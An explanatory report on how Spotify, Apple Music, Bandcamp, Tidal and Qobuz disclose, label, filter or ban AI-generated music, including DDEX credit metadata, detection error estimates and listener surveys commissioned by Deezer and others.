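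The distributor puts the answers into a metadata file and sends it to the streaming services with the audio. The file usually follows a format from DDEX, a music industry standards organisation. According to DDEX's *Electronic Release Notification Message Suite*, version 4.3.1 of the format added information on whether a generative tool made all or part of a recording, and whether it made a particular contribution, such as the vocals. DDEX calls its AI signal "very simple" for now and is discussing how to expand it. Each service decides how much of this information to show listeners.

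LabelGrid's *XML reference*, a distributor's technical guide, includes an invented song called "Midnight Run", written and produced by an equally invented Sarah Chen. It also shows how to credit an AI vocalist alongside her. Combining the two examples, and assuming that a person designed the cover, the file would contain these values:

| What the field describes | How much AI |
|---|---|
| Sarah Chen's work as composer and lyricist | None |
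| Sarah Chen's work as producer | None |
| The vocals, credited to generative AI | All |
| The track | Partly |
| The cover | None |
| The single as a whole | Partly |

A yes/no label can't express this. "Yes" would put the song in the same group as one that Suno made from a single line of text, and "no" would hide the synthetic singer. The AI lead vocal alone makes the song "AI-Generated" under the record industry's proposed labels, which ARIA, the Australian record companies' association, also defines.

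The summary values for tracks and releases are less reliable than the individual credits, and a service that displayed only the summaries would mislead its listeners. LabelGrid gives a track the higher of two values, one for the recording and one for the composition, so a song written entirely by a model is marked "All" even if humans perform all of it. A release gets the highest value among its tracks and its cover, so an album of ten human-made songs is marked "All" if its cover is fully AI-generated.

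"Partly" also covers a wide range of AI use. LabelGrid's form lets an artist choose between minor AI assistance and AI that generated "material portions" of the work, but the file records both as "Partly". The service can't tell from that value whether a model suggested one rhyme or wrote the chorus.

### Spotify's policy of September 2025

In August 2025, a few weeks after The Velvet Sundown became famous, Spotify told NPR that it "doesn't police the tools artists use in their creative process". GBH's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025) quotes the statement and explains that the band could stay because its profile did not impersonate an existing artist and so broke no rule.

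A month later Spotify announced a stricter policy. Spotify would still let artists choose their tools, but it would act against impersonation and spam and give artists a way to disclose AI use.

Spotify's impersonation rule allows a song to imitate an artist's voice only if that artist has authorised it. In 2023, Spotify and other services removed a song with cloned voices of Drake and The Weeknd after Universal invoked copyright. The new rule covers the voice itself. Spotify also promised to help artists who find someone else's music on their profile, and to let them report such music before its release.

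The spam filter identifies uploaders who deliver songs in bulk, upload duplicates, cut tracks short to collect more plays or use tricks to appear in searches. Spotify tags these uploaders and their tracks and stops recommending them. It planned to introduce the filter slowly to avoid penalising the wrong people. Because the filter targets behaviour, it is better suited to dealing with scripted bulk uploads than Deezer's switch is.

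Spotify said it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in the previous 12 months. This number isn't a count of AI tracks, because spam includes duplicates and very short tracks, which people can make without AI.

Spotify chose to have AI use disclosed in credits that follow the DDEX format, which it was helping to develop with distributors including Believe, CD Baby and DistroKid. It promised not to recommend a track less often because its artist had disclosed AI use.

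### AI credits in the Spotify app

Spotify launched a test version of the credits in April 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to show AI tags in Song Credits* reports, citing Billboard, that they began with DistroKid's users.

Listeners can find AI credits in Spotify's mobile app by opening a song's credits or scrolling down while it plays, according to the company's *AI Credits*. These credits can show that AI generated the lyrics, vocals, instruments or production. They do not appear on the artist's profile or as a label on the track, so someone looking through a playlist won't see them.

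In its instructions to distributors, Spotify asks for an AI credit only if AI completely generated a role. Distributors can't add free-text explanations, and the credits don't cover artwork or videos. If a person and a model both worked on the lyrics, Spotify asks for a separate credit for each, which shows that both contributed but not how much each wrote.

The credits for "Midnight Run" would list Sarah Chen as songwriter and producer and AI as the vocalist. This describes the song much better than any single label could, but only listeners who read the credits would see this information.

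Artists don't have to disclose AI use, and distributors don't have to add credits to songs they have already delivered, so a missing credit is weak evidence that a song was made without AI.

### AI Personas

Spotify's other label concerns the artist's identity. Carman (2026), in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI*, reported on 11 August that the company would soon identify "AI Personas", artists who present themselves with realistic AI-generated pictures of a person who doesn't exist.

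Spotify's *AI Persona Badging* explains that an artist with the badge may release music that is human-made, AI-generated or a mix of both, so the badge does not describe the music.

Artists can declare themselves AI Personas in their account settings. Spotify also reviews profiles itself, starting with artists whose audience exceeds a certain size. The badge reads "AI Persona" if the artist declared it and "Likely AI Persona" if Spotify decided on it. Artists can confirm or appeal a "Likely AI Persona" badge, which stays if they do nothing. Spotify makes the final decision and may review a profile again if the artist changes the name or picture.

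Spotify announced that from mid-September the badge would appear on profiles, in search results and beside songs in playlists. In October, its help page still listed playlists as "coming soon".

The badge has a much bigger effect than an AI credit because Spotify leaves AI Personas out of its recommendations, except for listeners who show that they want this music, for example by following the artist.

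Spotify's reason is that listeners dislike finding out that an artist who seemed human is not. It argues that it can say clearly whether a profile represents a real person, even though artists use AI in many ways.

### The request for an AI filter

This difference is also Spotify's main argument against a general AI label. In 2025 it described AI use as "a spectrum, not a binary" and said it treats all music equally, regardless of the tools used to make it.

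The argument is convincing for "Midnight Run", but less so for a song that came entirely from one prompt. Spotify could label a song as fully AI-generated if the credits list AI for every role, and show only the detailed credits for all other songs. That way it would not have to decide how much AI use warrants a label.

Listeners have petitioned on Spotify's community forum for a way to switch off AI songs. Digimuziek counted 15,000 of them, a tiny part of Spotify's audience, but few people visit a company's forum to vote on a feature, so the number is weak evidence of what other listeners want.

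Spotify would find this switch harder to build than Deezer would, because Spotify relies on voluntary disclosure of AI use. If the switch hid every song with an AI vocal credit, "Midnight Run" would disappear because Sarah Chen disclosed its AI vocals, while all the songs from a bulk uploader who disclosed nothing would remain visible. Other artists would soon learn not to disclose. A useful filter would also need AI detection, which Spotify could develop itself or license from Deezer.

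Spotify could more easily offer a switch for AI Personas, since it already checks those itself. But that switch would not hide a fully AI-generated song by an artist whose profile picture is a cartoon.

### Apple's Transparency Tags

Apple introduced its disclosure system on 4 March 2026 in a newsletter to record labels and distributors, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags*. The tags separate the parts of a release, and Apple (2026) defines them in its technical specification for music deliveries:

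- Track: AI generated a material portion of the sound recording.
- Composition: AI generated a material portion of the lyrics or another part of the composition.
- Artwork: AI generated a material portion of the album's still or moving artwork.
- Music Video: AI generated a material portion of the visuals.

In October 2026 Apple added a fifth tag, Persona, for artists who appear as realistic humans but do not exist. Like Spotify's badge, it doesn't depend on whether the music involves AI. Apple's definition explicitly excludes robots, mascots, logos and obviously stylised characters.

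At first Apple described the tags as optional and let its partners decide what counted as AI-generated. 9to5Mac's *Apple Music introduces metadata tags to disclose AI-generated content* noted that they would later be required for new music. Listeners couldn't see the tags. Apple presented them as a first step towards giving the music industry data it could use, according to Engadget's *Apple Music can now flag AI content*.

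On 20 August Apple told its partners that they would have to use the tags whenever AI created "a material portion of the content". It also announced that listeners would see the tags as "Made With AI" labels later in the year. Complete Music Update's *Apple Music to start labelling tracks ‘Made With AI’* (2026) quotes Apple as saying that it relies on record labels and distributors because they "are best positioned to know how their content was created".

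Complete Music Update finds the wording vague. Apple's general test is whether a material portion is AI-generated. Its email mentions tracks "primarily derived from a generative AI service", which sounds like YouTube's threshold, but these are only one example of what partners have to tag. An AI lead vocal is surely a material portion, so "Midnight Run" would need the Track tag even if nobody thought the song was primarily made by AI. It is unclear whether an AI-generated tambourine would also require the tag.

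The October version of Apple's specification still describes the tags as optional and states that if a provider leaves them out, "none is assumed". This seems to contradict the August decision, but "optional" probably means only that Apple's system has to accept files without tags, since a song made without AI needs none. Apple treats its notice for explicit lyrics the same way.

A drawback of Apple's system is that artists who used no AI, forgot the tag or are hiding their use of AI all submit songs without a tag. In a DDEX file, an artist can explicitly state "None", a claim that may turn out to be false.

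### Whether the "Made With AI" label is live

Apple has not given a launch date, according to The Next Web's *Apple Music will label AI songs*, and there is no clear evidence that listeners can see the label yet. Apple's news for music partners lists no launch up to 16 November, but this is weak evidence that the label hasn't launched, because the list also omits the tags' introduction in March and the new requirement in August.

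It is also unclear how specific the label will be. Alston (2026), in *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*, expects it to appear on tagged music, compositions, artwork and videos. If a human band's album had an AI-generated cover and "Made With AI" appeared beside its title, many people would conclude that the music was AI-generated too. Apple uses separate tags for these elements, so the label could prevent this confusion by showing which tag applies.

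Reports differ on when Oliver Schusser, the head of Apple Music, said that AI music made up over a third of uploads but under 0.5% of plays. MacRumors dated the figures to April, while 凤凰网's *苹果 Apple Music 不想放过任何一首 AI 音乐* (2026) says he gave them on a Billboard podcast in the week before the August email. He may have repeated them, or one report may have the wrong date. The date matters for any comparison with Deezer, whose own AI share rose considerably between April and July.

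Apple probably analyses the audio, because it could hardly have worked out the share from optional tags that it introduced only in March. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Apple Music durcit le ton sur les morceaux générés par IA* that Apple has a tool for verifying the tags.

### Four songs under both systems

The table applies the rules to "Midnight Run" and three other songs, assuming that the artists disclose everything.

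| Song and artist | Spotify's AI credits | Spotify's AI Persona badge | Apple's tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Midnight Run", with a real photo of Sarah Chen | Vocals | No | Track |
| A song made entirely from a prompt, by an artist shown as a cartoon cat | Lyrics, vocals, instruments, production | No | Track, Composition |
| A human band's recording of lyrics that a model wrote | Lyrics | No | Composition |
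| A song without any AI, by an artist shown as a realistic person who doesn't exist | None | Yes | Persona |

Spotify's rule on AI Personas removes only the last song from recommendations, and that song is the only one with no AI in its music. The cartoon cat's song can still reach listeners through Spotify's playlists, unless the company considers it spam or low-effort music, which it tries not to recommend.

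The rule makes sense if the aim is to stop artists from deceiving people about who they are. It is less suited to keeping AI music out of recommendations, because someone with a catalogue of Suno songs can easily avoid it by replacing the portrait of an invented singer with a drawing. It also makes a musician who writes and records her own songs but hides behind an AI-generated face choose between her privacy and Spotify's recommendations.

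Apple's tags distinguish these cases well, but if every tag produces the same "Made With AI" label, listeners won't see how the first three songs differ.

WIN, which represents independent record companies, supports the record industry's simpler system of two labels. Its *Music Community Introduces New Labelling Program to Distinguish Generative AI* argues that fans can understand these labels immediately. This is a reasonable argument, because few listeners will study a list of roles before they play a song. A service could offer both by showing one of the two labels beside the song and letting listeners open the full credits from it.

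### Whether people who hide AI use will declare it

The obvious weakness of disclosure is that people who want to hide their use of AI can choose not to disclose it. PPC Land's *Apple Music's new AI tags put the honesty burden on labels* raised this problem when Apple introduced its tags.

One reply is that contracts and penalties can make concealment expensive. An uploader who thinks only about money will disclose AI use if

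chance of being caught × loss if caught > cost of disclosing

Suppose a song earns €100 a year and an AI label would cost the uploader €30 in lost plays. If the service has a 50% chance of catching an undeclared AI song and removes the ones it catches, hiding the AI costs €50 on average, so disclosing is cheaper. But if the uploader can put the song back the next day under another name and loses only €10, hiding the AI costs €5 on average, which is less than the cost of the label.

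Penalties will therefore work much better on established artists than on people with disposable accounts. Apple could address this by penalising the distributor, which has a large business to protect and can't easily start again under a new name. The distributor would then have a reason to check its customers, but it could also start removing doubtful songs by honest musicians, who have already complained about DistroKid's takedowns.

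Complete Music Update's account of the August email mentions no penalty for a missing tag. Apple can confront distributors through the reports on fraudulent streams that it already sends them. Since 28 September, these reports have included songs used to disguise the manipulation of other songs.

A service can also check disclosures by analysing the audio. This should work best for fully AI-generated songs, where a detector has the most to find and uploaders are most likely to lie. If Apple's tool finds strong signs of AI in an untagged song, Apple can ask the distributor to explain. Offstep, another distributor, makes artists choose one of four levels of AI use and says its process helps confirm that they are acting in good faith.

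A service that can detect these songs reliably, though, hardly needs uploaders to disclose them. Disclosure is more useful for songs that a detector can't identify, such as a human band's recording of a tune that a model generated. Only the people involved know where the tune came from, and better detection is unlikely to change that.

It helps that many of these artists don't want to deceive anyone. Spotify doesn't recommend their songs less because of an AI credit, and Sarah Chen might want listeners to know that she wrote and produced her song herself. But the rules may change. ONErpm tells artists that its questions help to prepare their catalogues for "future market changes", and Spotify tells distributors that its approach may change over time. In December YouTube stopped paying subscription money for fully AI-generated tracks. An artist who discloses AI use while doing so is harmless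 gives the services information that they could later use to pay her less.

A service could reduce this fear by promising never to use a voluntary disclosure of partial AI use to cut payments. Spotify's 2025 promise covers recommendations but not royalties.

### How often uploaders disclose AI use

Neither company has published the share of AI songs whose uploaders disclose the use of AI. Spotify says that artists are eager to be transparent and that it receives "tens of thousands" of AI credits a day. The number of songs may be lower, because each credit covers only one role and a fully AI-generated song could have four, for lyrics, vocals, instruments and production.

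Suppose that Spotify receives as many fully AI-generated tracks as Deezer, which counted nearly 75,000 a day in June 2026. If every uploader disclosed everything, Spotify would receive

75,000 tracks × 4 credits = 300,000 credits a day

"Tens of thousands" could mean anything from 20,000 to just under 100,000, or 7% to 33% of that total. But if uploaders gave only one credit per song, 20,000 credits would cover 27% of the songs and 75,000 would cover all of them. Some credits also belong to AI-assisted songs, and many distributors could not yet send credits. Spotify's figure could therefore reflect either widespread concealment or fairly good disclosure.

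In December, a Guardian investigation found fully AI-generated songs with millions of plays and no label, which shows that undisclosed AI use extends to popular music. This is stronger evidence about Spotify than about Apple Music, because if Apple's label is not live yet, a distributor may have tagged a song correctly without listeners seeing a label.

Apple is in the best position to measure whether making disclosure compulsory has changed what uploaders do. If its tool can identify fully AI-generated songs, Apple could count how many arrived with a Track tag before the August email and how many have one now.

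## Bandcamp, Tidal and Qobuz: bans and stricter rules

Three smaller services have stricter rules than Spotify and Apple Music. Bandcamp banned music made largely by AI in January 2026. Tidal will start deleting fully AI-generated tracks on 9 December, and Qobuz's contracts forbid their delivery.

### Bandcamp's ban

Bandcamp announced its ban in a Reddit post on 13 January. According to Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026), the ban covers music and audio "generated wholly or in substantial part by AI".

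A second rule prohibits using AI tools to "impersonate other artists or styles". Bandcamp probably means imitations of particular artists, since MusicRadar reports that it ties the rule to its existing policies on impersonation and intellectual property. Taken literally, however, the rule would also stop a guitarist from using AI to sound like a 1960s surf band, even though musicians have always been free to copy a style without AI.

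Bandcamp asks its users to report music that seems to be made entirely or largely with generative AI. It also reserves the right to remove music "on suspicion of being AI-generated", as quoted by The Wire. The law firm CMS writes that Bandcamp appears to review the reports by hand. CMS considers this a notable limitation because 97% of participants in one study couldn't tell whether tracks were wholly AI-generated. Reports also depend on somebody listening, so an AI album that nobody plays is unlikely to be reported.

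The music blog Can This Even Be Called Music welcomed the ban but called it "toothless" in *Bandcamp Should Do More to Protect Artists and Fans* (2026). The blogger could not yet find an option for AI in the report form and feared that bots could upload more albums than Bandcamp's staff could review. The post proposed a detector that would reject AI music at upload and flag the account. This would catch far more songs, but it could also flag a musician for using AI before anyone had heard the record.

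Bandcamp does not seem to have published how many releases it has removed, so outsiders can't tell how well the reports work.

### Tidal's label and its ban

Tidal tried a milder policy first. On 29 June 2026 it said it would accept AI-generated music but tag it and pay no royalties on it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties*. The tags arrived on 15 July, the day the policy took effect according to The Next Web's *TIDAL will strip royalties from AI-generated music* (2026).

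The tag identifies only recordings that Tidal considers wholly AI-generated. The 30 June version of Tidal's *AI Policy* applied to "music" in general. By August, the policy applied to "recordings", and Tidal had added that it would take no action over AI-generated compositions. A band can therefore record an AI-written song without breaking the rule.

The August version also describes a setting that lets listeners turn off AI-labelled recordings. These recordings then won't play at all, whereas Deezer has promised only to remove them from search results. On Tidal, they also disappear from the listener's personalised recommendations, usually within a day. This suggests that Tidal may still recommend AI songs to people who haven't changed the setting.

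On 24 November, Tidal announced that it would ban these recordings. Houghton (2026), in *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks*, describes three rules that apply from 9 December:

- Tidal will delete the fully AI-generated tracks it already has, and expects to finish by the beginning of 2027.
- Distributors may no longer deliver such tracks.
- Tidal will reject any track whose metadata states that AI alone generated it.

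Tidal uses a detector from Ircam Amplify, the commercial arm of a French music research institute, to find tracks without such a statement. The detector may miss some of them, which would leave honest uploaders worse off than those who omit the statement and go undetected.

### Tidal's figures

Tidal identified 43% of the tracks it received over 90 days as wholly AI-generated, and more than 60% of those it received on 6 November. It has tagged about 27 million tracks, 94% of which it attributes to Suno. Robert Andersen, who leads Tidal, expects to delete 29 million. Boles (2026), in *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9*, notes that none of the reports explains the gap between the two totals. New uploads could account for part of it, since Andersen expects to reject 80,000 to 85,000 tracks a day, and at that rate more than a million would have arrived between the announcement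 and the ban.

Andersen's argument for the ban also relies heavily on the figure that 96% of the tagged tracks had no plays in three months. Houghton describes them as noise that "96% of listeners ignore", but GeekRadar's *Tidal will remove fully AI-generated tracks* (2026) points out that the figure is a share of recordings, not subscribers. People or bots still played the other 4%, about 1.1 million tracks. Tidal also hasn't said what share of its human-made tracks went unplayed, so the 96% doesn't show that AI songs are unusually unpopular.

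Tidal says that AI-generated music diverts royalties from artists. That was a good reason to stop paying royalties on it, but Tidal had already stopped, so deleting the tracks saves no more royalties.

Impersonation is a better reason for a ban. Tidal has removed more than 65,000 tracks that it suspected of using real artists' names. GeekRadar notes that withholding royalties does little to help a fan who searches for a singer and finds someone else's recording under the singer's name. Boles adds that Tidal will no longer have to store and index millions of files that almost nobody plays.

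### Qobuz's charter

Qobuz, a French streaming service that also sells downloads, published its rules in February 2026. Its *AI Charter*, dated January, opposes "industrial production" of AI music but supports artists who use AI for mixing, mastering or help with composition. Qobuz's contracts prohibit delivery of fully AI-generated music.

Much of the charter concerns Qobuz's own work. Its staff choose the albums and playlists it features, and people write its articles, though AI translates them. It buys only AI-free stock images. It promises never to generate music for its catalogue or promote fully AI-generated music. Qobuz may still use AI for tasks such as search and first-level customer support.

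Qobuz's personalised recommendations come from an algorithm that uses artist information from its editors and outside partners. Qobuz claims in its charter that fraudulent AI music has "no chance" of being featured without reliable metadata and an authentic artist profile. This is too confident, because the Velvet Sundown had a plausible profile and Spotify's algorithm recommended the band for weeks.

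Qobuz says in its charter that its detector is still in development and that no method can reliably identify all AI music, especially when people made part of it.

On 26 February, Qobuz (2026) announced that it had started analysing its catalogue with its own detector and that tags for fully AI-generated tracks would be visible in all its apps "in the coming months". In the same announcement, Qobuz states that AI-generated content is "removed upon detection", which would leave nothing to tag. It may mean that it removes fraudulent uploads and tags the rest, since it separately reserves the right to remove music that impersonates artists or manipulates streams.

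It is also unclear whether Qobuz has introduced the tags. *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026) listed Qobuz in November among the services that label AI music, but this may only reflect the February announcement.

### Why smaller services can go further

Of the three services, Bandcamp has the business least like Spotify's. Fans buy records from particular artists, and Bandcamp takes a share of each sale. Its co-founder Ethan Diamond told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020), "We only make money if the artist makes a whole lot more." Artists are paid from their own sales rather than a shared royalty pool, so using bots to play an AI song thousands of times takes nothing from other artists. Bandcamp needs buyers to believe that their money supports a musician, and a ban on AI music helps reassure them.

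Tidal and Qobuz sell subscriptions, but to a narrower group of customers. 404 Media describes Tidal's listeners as people who care about high-quality audio and may own $200 converters for their computers. Qobuz has about 1.2 million monthly users, according to AI Musicpreneur (2026), and advertises its human editors. A promise of human-made music suits both companies' image, and the subscribers it attracts could make up for losing a few who like AI songs.

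The number of uploads is only a partial explanation. If Tidal's 80,000 to 85,000 daily rejections are 43% of its deliveries, it receives about 190,000 tracks a day, slightly more than Deezer's 180,000 in October. Distributors send much of the same music to every service, however small its audience. YouTube has a bigger problem because anyone can upload to it directly.

Boles argues that Tidal could move first because hardly anyone plays its AI tracks, and that the decision would be harder for a service where they earned real streams. But Apple puts AI music at less than 0.5% of listening, so it would not lose much either. Wrongful removals may matter more than lost streams. A musician wrongly removed from Tidal probably loses a small part of her streaming income, while the same mistake by Spotify could cost her most of it.

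Larger companies also have AI products to protect. Google has Lyria, and Houghton reports that Spotify has made deals to let subscribers create AI remixes. Either company would find it awkward to ban music its own customers make. Qobuz doesn't have this conflict because it has ruled out generating music for its catalogue.

Being small doesn't force a service to choose a ban, though. Deezer is also much smaller than Spotify and keeps most AI-generated tracks.

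### Arguments for a ban

Bandcamp's main argument is trust. CDM quotes it as wanting fans to "have confidence that the music they find on Bandcamp was created by humans". A ban that works spares listeners from having to check each song for a label and know what the label means. This matters more when someone pays for a whole album than when they can skip a song after ten seconds.

The argument for a ban is stronger when buyers pay artists directly. Many people buy a record partly to support the person who made it, so a buyer who later learns that the singer doesn't exist has spent the money without supporting an artist as they intended. An AI label could prevent this if the seller were honest, but a seller who invented a singer has a strong incentive to hide it.

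A ban is also simpler to run, because a service that keeps AI tracks has to decide whether to recommend them, what to pay for them and how to let listeners hide them. Tidal had policies on all three in the summer but dropped them within five months.

GeekRadar objects that a ban takes the choice away from people who want to hear these songs. That is true, but the loss is modest as long as the songs remain on other services. It would be much greater if every service banned them, as Andersen has called for.

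### The unclear middle

The rule is simple to apply only when a song uses no AI or is entirely AI-generated. The table applies the three services' rules to five songs, including "Midnight Run", the invented song with human writing and production but an AI singer. Most of the entries are interpretations, because the services have not published decisions on such cases.

| Song | Bandcamp | Tidal from 9 December | Qobuz |
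|---|---|---|---|
| A model makes everything from a prompt | Banned | Banned | Banned by contract |
| A person writes the words and tune, and Suno performs them | Probably banned | Probably banned | Unclear |
| "Midnight Run" | Probably banned | Allowed if people made some of the sound | Probably allowed |
| A human band plays a song that a model wrote | Unclear | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| People make the recording, and AI mixes it | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

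The Wire criticises Bandcamp's phrase "substantial part" for implying a measurable cut-off where none exists, since musicians already use algorithms for tasks such as pitch correction. Pitch correction is not the best example, because hardly anyone would say it generates a song. "Midnight Run" is a harder case, because the voice is surely a substantial part of it, but so are the words, the tune and the production.

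Tidal's rule covers only "wholly" AI-generated music, so it is easier to apply than Bandcamp's but lets much more AI music through. Tidal acknowledges in its August policy that a track that is 99% AI-generated may remain unlabelled. As on YouTube, uploaders could get around the rule by adding a short human part. Tidal plans to extend its rules to "substantially" AI-generated recordings as detection improves, which would bring them closer to Bandcamp's and make them harder to apply.

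Bans can also exclude people who can't play or sing. Suppose a songwriter who has lost her voice to illness writes the words and tune of a song and has Suno perform it. Tidal judges the recording, so it would probably delete the song even though she composed all of it. She could hire a singer, but she may not be able to afford one. If Tidal labeled the song instead, listeners would know the voice was synthetic and could still hear the song.

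Some experimental musicians use AI as an instrument, and the phrase "substantial part" in Bandcamp's ban could easily cover their work. yewknee's *AI and The Bandcamp Community* (2026), a blog post supporting the ban, recommends a rebuttal by one of these musicians, Holly Herndon. It also favours Ampwall's similar but more nuanced rule over Bandcamp's.

### Mistakes and appeals

Ircam Amplify claims that its detector wrongly flags less than 0.02% of human-made music. At Tidal's current rate of deliveries, that would be at most

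109,000 other tracks a day × 0.0002 ≈ 22 wrong rejections a day, or about 8,000 a year

The risk is larger for Tidal's existing catalogue. Tidal says the tagged tracks make up 6.3% of it, which implies a total of about 430 million tracks. That total is surprisingly high, but if it is right, an error rate of 0.02% would mean about 80,000 wrongly deleted human recordings. The actual number of wrongful deletions may be much lower, because 0.02% is an upper limit and Tidal could check doubtful cases. Deleting only tracks that nobody plays would still put human recordings at risk, since many little-known musicians go months without a stream.

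Boles wanted Tidal to publish an appeals route before 9 December and wrote that none of the reports described one, but Tidal's support page already had one in August. Artists can use a form to report a wrong tag on their track, and listeners can use it to report untagged AI songs. The page gives no deadline for a decision. The lack of a deadline was tolerable when an appeal concerned a label and some royalties, but a new single that is missing for its first month may never recover.

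Qobuz's charter and February announcement don't mention appeals. Bandcamp can remove music on suspicion alone, a practice that Side-Line's *Bandcamp bans AI music uploads with new generative AI policy* calls "community policing by suspicion". A musician with an unusually smooth voice, or with a rival who files reports, might have to prove that she made her own record.

Journalists covering the three services' rules have not named any musician whose human-made music the services removed by mistake, and Tidal has not yet begun its deletions. The closest documented dispute is the complaint on Deezer's forum about an AI cover to which the songwriter had added a vocal harmony.

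If a human performed the harmony, the recording was not wholly AI-generated, and Tidal's rule should allow it. But Tidal's detector might flag it, as Deezer's did. The songwriter would then have trouble appealing, because Tidal invites appeals from artists who "did not use AI to create the recording".

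## What listeners want, and what they can hear

Deezer says user demand is the main reason for its exclusion toggle. Wendel supports this with one figure from a 2025 survey that Deezer commissioned, in which 45% of streaming users wanted such a filter. The survey covered streaming users in general, most of whom presumably use services other than Deezer.

### Deezer's two surveys

Ipsos, a market research company, has run the survey twice for Deezer. The first round, held online from 6 to 10 October 2025, surveyed 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the United Kingdom, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. The second, which Deezer published on 17 November 2026, surveyed 9,000 people in the same countries. About three-quarters of participants in each round used streaming services.

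The 2025 figures below come from Wendel. The 2026 figures come from Wendel and from *Deezer-Studie* (Schwarzkopp, 2026), a report for the German trade magazine MusikWoche.

| Who answered | Answer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | AI music should have a clear label | 80% | 80% |
| Streaming users | I want to know when a service recommends fully AI-generated music | 73% | 72% |
| Streaming users | I would like to filter it out | 45% | 41% |
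| Streaming users | I would skip it without listening | 40% | 43% |
| Streaming users | I would listen at least once, out of curiosity | 66% | 61% |

The two 80% figures come from slightly different questions. The 2025 question was about fully AI-generated music, while the 2026 one was about labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. People therefore seem to want more labels than they are getting, since Deezer intends to label only fully AI-generated music and YouTube labels songs made "primarily" with AI.

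People may not want the same label on everything. In the 2026 survey, 54% found it unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, but 45% found it acceptable for the artist to use AI to produce, mix or master one. According to Schwarzkopp, Germans most often wanted a label to show how the artist had used AI, an option 48% chose. Spotify's detailed AI credits come closer to that than a single badge does.

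The share who would use a filter fell by four points between the surveys. With 6,791 streaming users in the first round and 6,672 in the second, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 6,791 + 0.41 × 0.59 ÷ 6,672) ≈ 0.9 percentage points

The fall is more than four times that, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. Fewer people are curious about AI music and more say they would skip it, so the fall doesn't mean that people have warmed to it. But Deezer's best evidence of demand for the toggle was a year old when the company announced it, and the newer figure is lower.

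Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. In 2026, 43% of streaming users said they would skip fully AI-generated music without listening, and 61% said they would listen at least once. These add up to 104%, so at least 4% said both. They may have been thinking of different occasions, or they may not have thought about it much, which is common when a survey asks about a situation people have never knowingly faced.

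### Differences between countries

Support for labels is highest in France, where 88% want them on fully AI-generated music and 90% on AI-assisted music. The two-point gap is probably noise, since it would be odd to care more about a song made partly with AI than about one made entirely by it. In Germany, where Ipsos questioned 1,000 people, 79% want labels on fully AI-generated music.

Brazilians are the most positive about the technology, with 61% agreeing that AI could be a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35% across all eight countries. Reported exposure is lowest in Japan, where 46% say they have never listened to fully AI-generated music, compared with 32% overall.

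American opinion has changed the most. The share who see AI as a valuable tool for musicians fell 17 points in a year, to 37%, and the share who expect it to play a significant part in music creation fell 11 points, to 51%. The share who fear a loss of creativity rose four points, to 69%. These questions were about AI in music generally, so the answers don't show whether more Americans now want a filter.

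Other American data are consistent with this. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that net interest in AI music, as measured by the entertainment data company Luminate, fell from -13% in May 2025 to -20% in November, with an especially notable decline among young listeners. A negative figure means that more people are against AI music than for it. Luminate's question included partial uses of AI, such as writing lyrics.

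### Surveys that Deezer did not pay for

Deezer's 2025 questionnaire began with a listening test that nearly everyone failed. Luminate's *Consumers Prefer to Know When Gen AI Is Used* points out that participants gave their views on disclosure after the test. More than half had felt uncomfortable about being unable to tell AI-generated songs from human-made ones, and people who have just been fooled may find labels more attractive.

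YouGov's *Nordic Digital Music Survey* (2026) is a useful check on Deezer's result because its description of the method mentions no listening test. YouGov surveyed 4,033 people aged 12 to 65 in Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland in June and July 2026, and 77% wanted streaming services to label music that AI creates without human creativity, up from 58% in 2024. That is close to Deezer's 80%, so the listening test probably had little effect on Deezer's result.

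The two surveys are much further apart on filters. In the Nordic countries, 74% think it should be possible to filter AI-generated music out of recommendations and playlists, while only 41% of Deezer's streaming users would like to filter it out. The wording probably explains a lot of the gap, since someone who would never use a filter can still agree that it should exist. The countries also differ, and Nordic listeners may dislike AI music more.

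Neither question asked people to give anything up. Another question in the Nordic survey asked whether they would be willing to pay more for a music subscription if they knew that the people who write and perform the music were paid better. Only 22% said they would, and 53% said they would not. The figures of 77% and 80% therefore don't show that listeners would pay extra for labels or change service to get them.

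The Nordic survey also had sponsors with an interest in the results. CISAC's *Nordic Digital Music Survey 2026* names them as Koda, TONO and Teosto, which manage songwriters' rights in Denmark, Norway and Finland. In Britain, the record industry's trade body, the BPI, commissioned a survey of more than 1,750 music consumers, who also wanted clear labels on music made solely by AI, according to Music Week's *BPI survey reveals fans want greater transparency over AI-generated music*. All these organisations would like stricter treatment of AI music, and sponsors choose the questions. Still, three surveys in different countries found majorities in favour of labels so large that more neutral wording would be unlikely to reverse them.

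### The blind test that 97% failed

The best-known result of the 2025 survey is that 97% of people "couldn't tell the difference" between fully AI-generated and human-made music. Participants had to decide whether each of three tracks was fully AI-generated, and two were. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) adds that all three were rock and the human-made one was an excerpt from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

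Deezer's announcement doesn't explain the scoring, but "failed" almost certainly means getting at least one of the three wrong. Someone who tossed a coin for each track would pass with a probability of

½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8 = 12.5%

If the 9,000 participants had guessed by tossing coins, about 1,125 would have passed, but only about 270 did. That is far worse than chance, which is strange if they couldn't hear a difference.

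One explanation is that people tend to assume a song is human-made. Suppose that listeners can't hear any difference at all but call only one song in five AI-generated. They then get each AI song right 20% of the time and the human one right 80% of the time:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2%

That is almost exactly Deezer's result. Random guessing would also come close if the questionnaire offered "I don't know" as a third answer, because (1/3)³ is 3.7%. A third possibility is that the Juicy Lucy recording, more than 50 years old, sounded artificial to many people. Deezer could settle this by publishing the answers for each track.

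Without those answers, nobody can work out how well people did on the average track. If everyone who failed got all three wrong, they identified only 3% of the tracks correctly. If everyone who failed got two right, the average was

(97% × 2 + 3% × 3) ÷ 3 ≈ 68%

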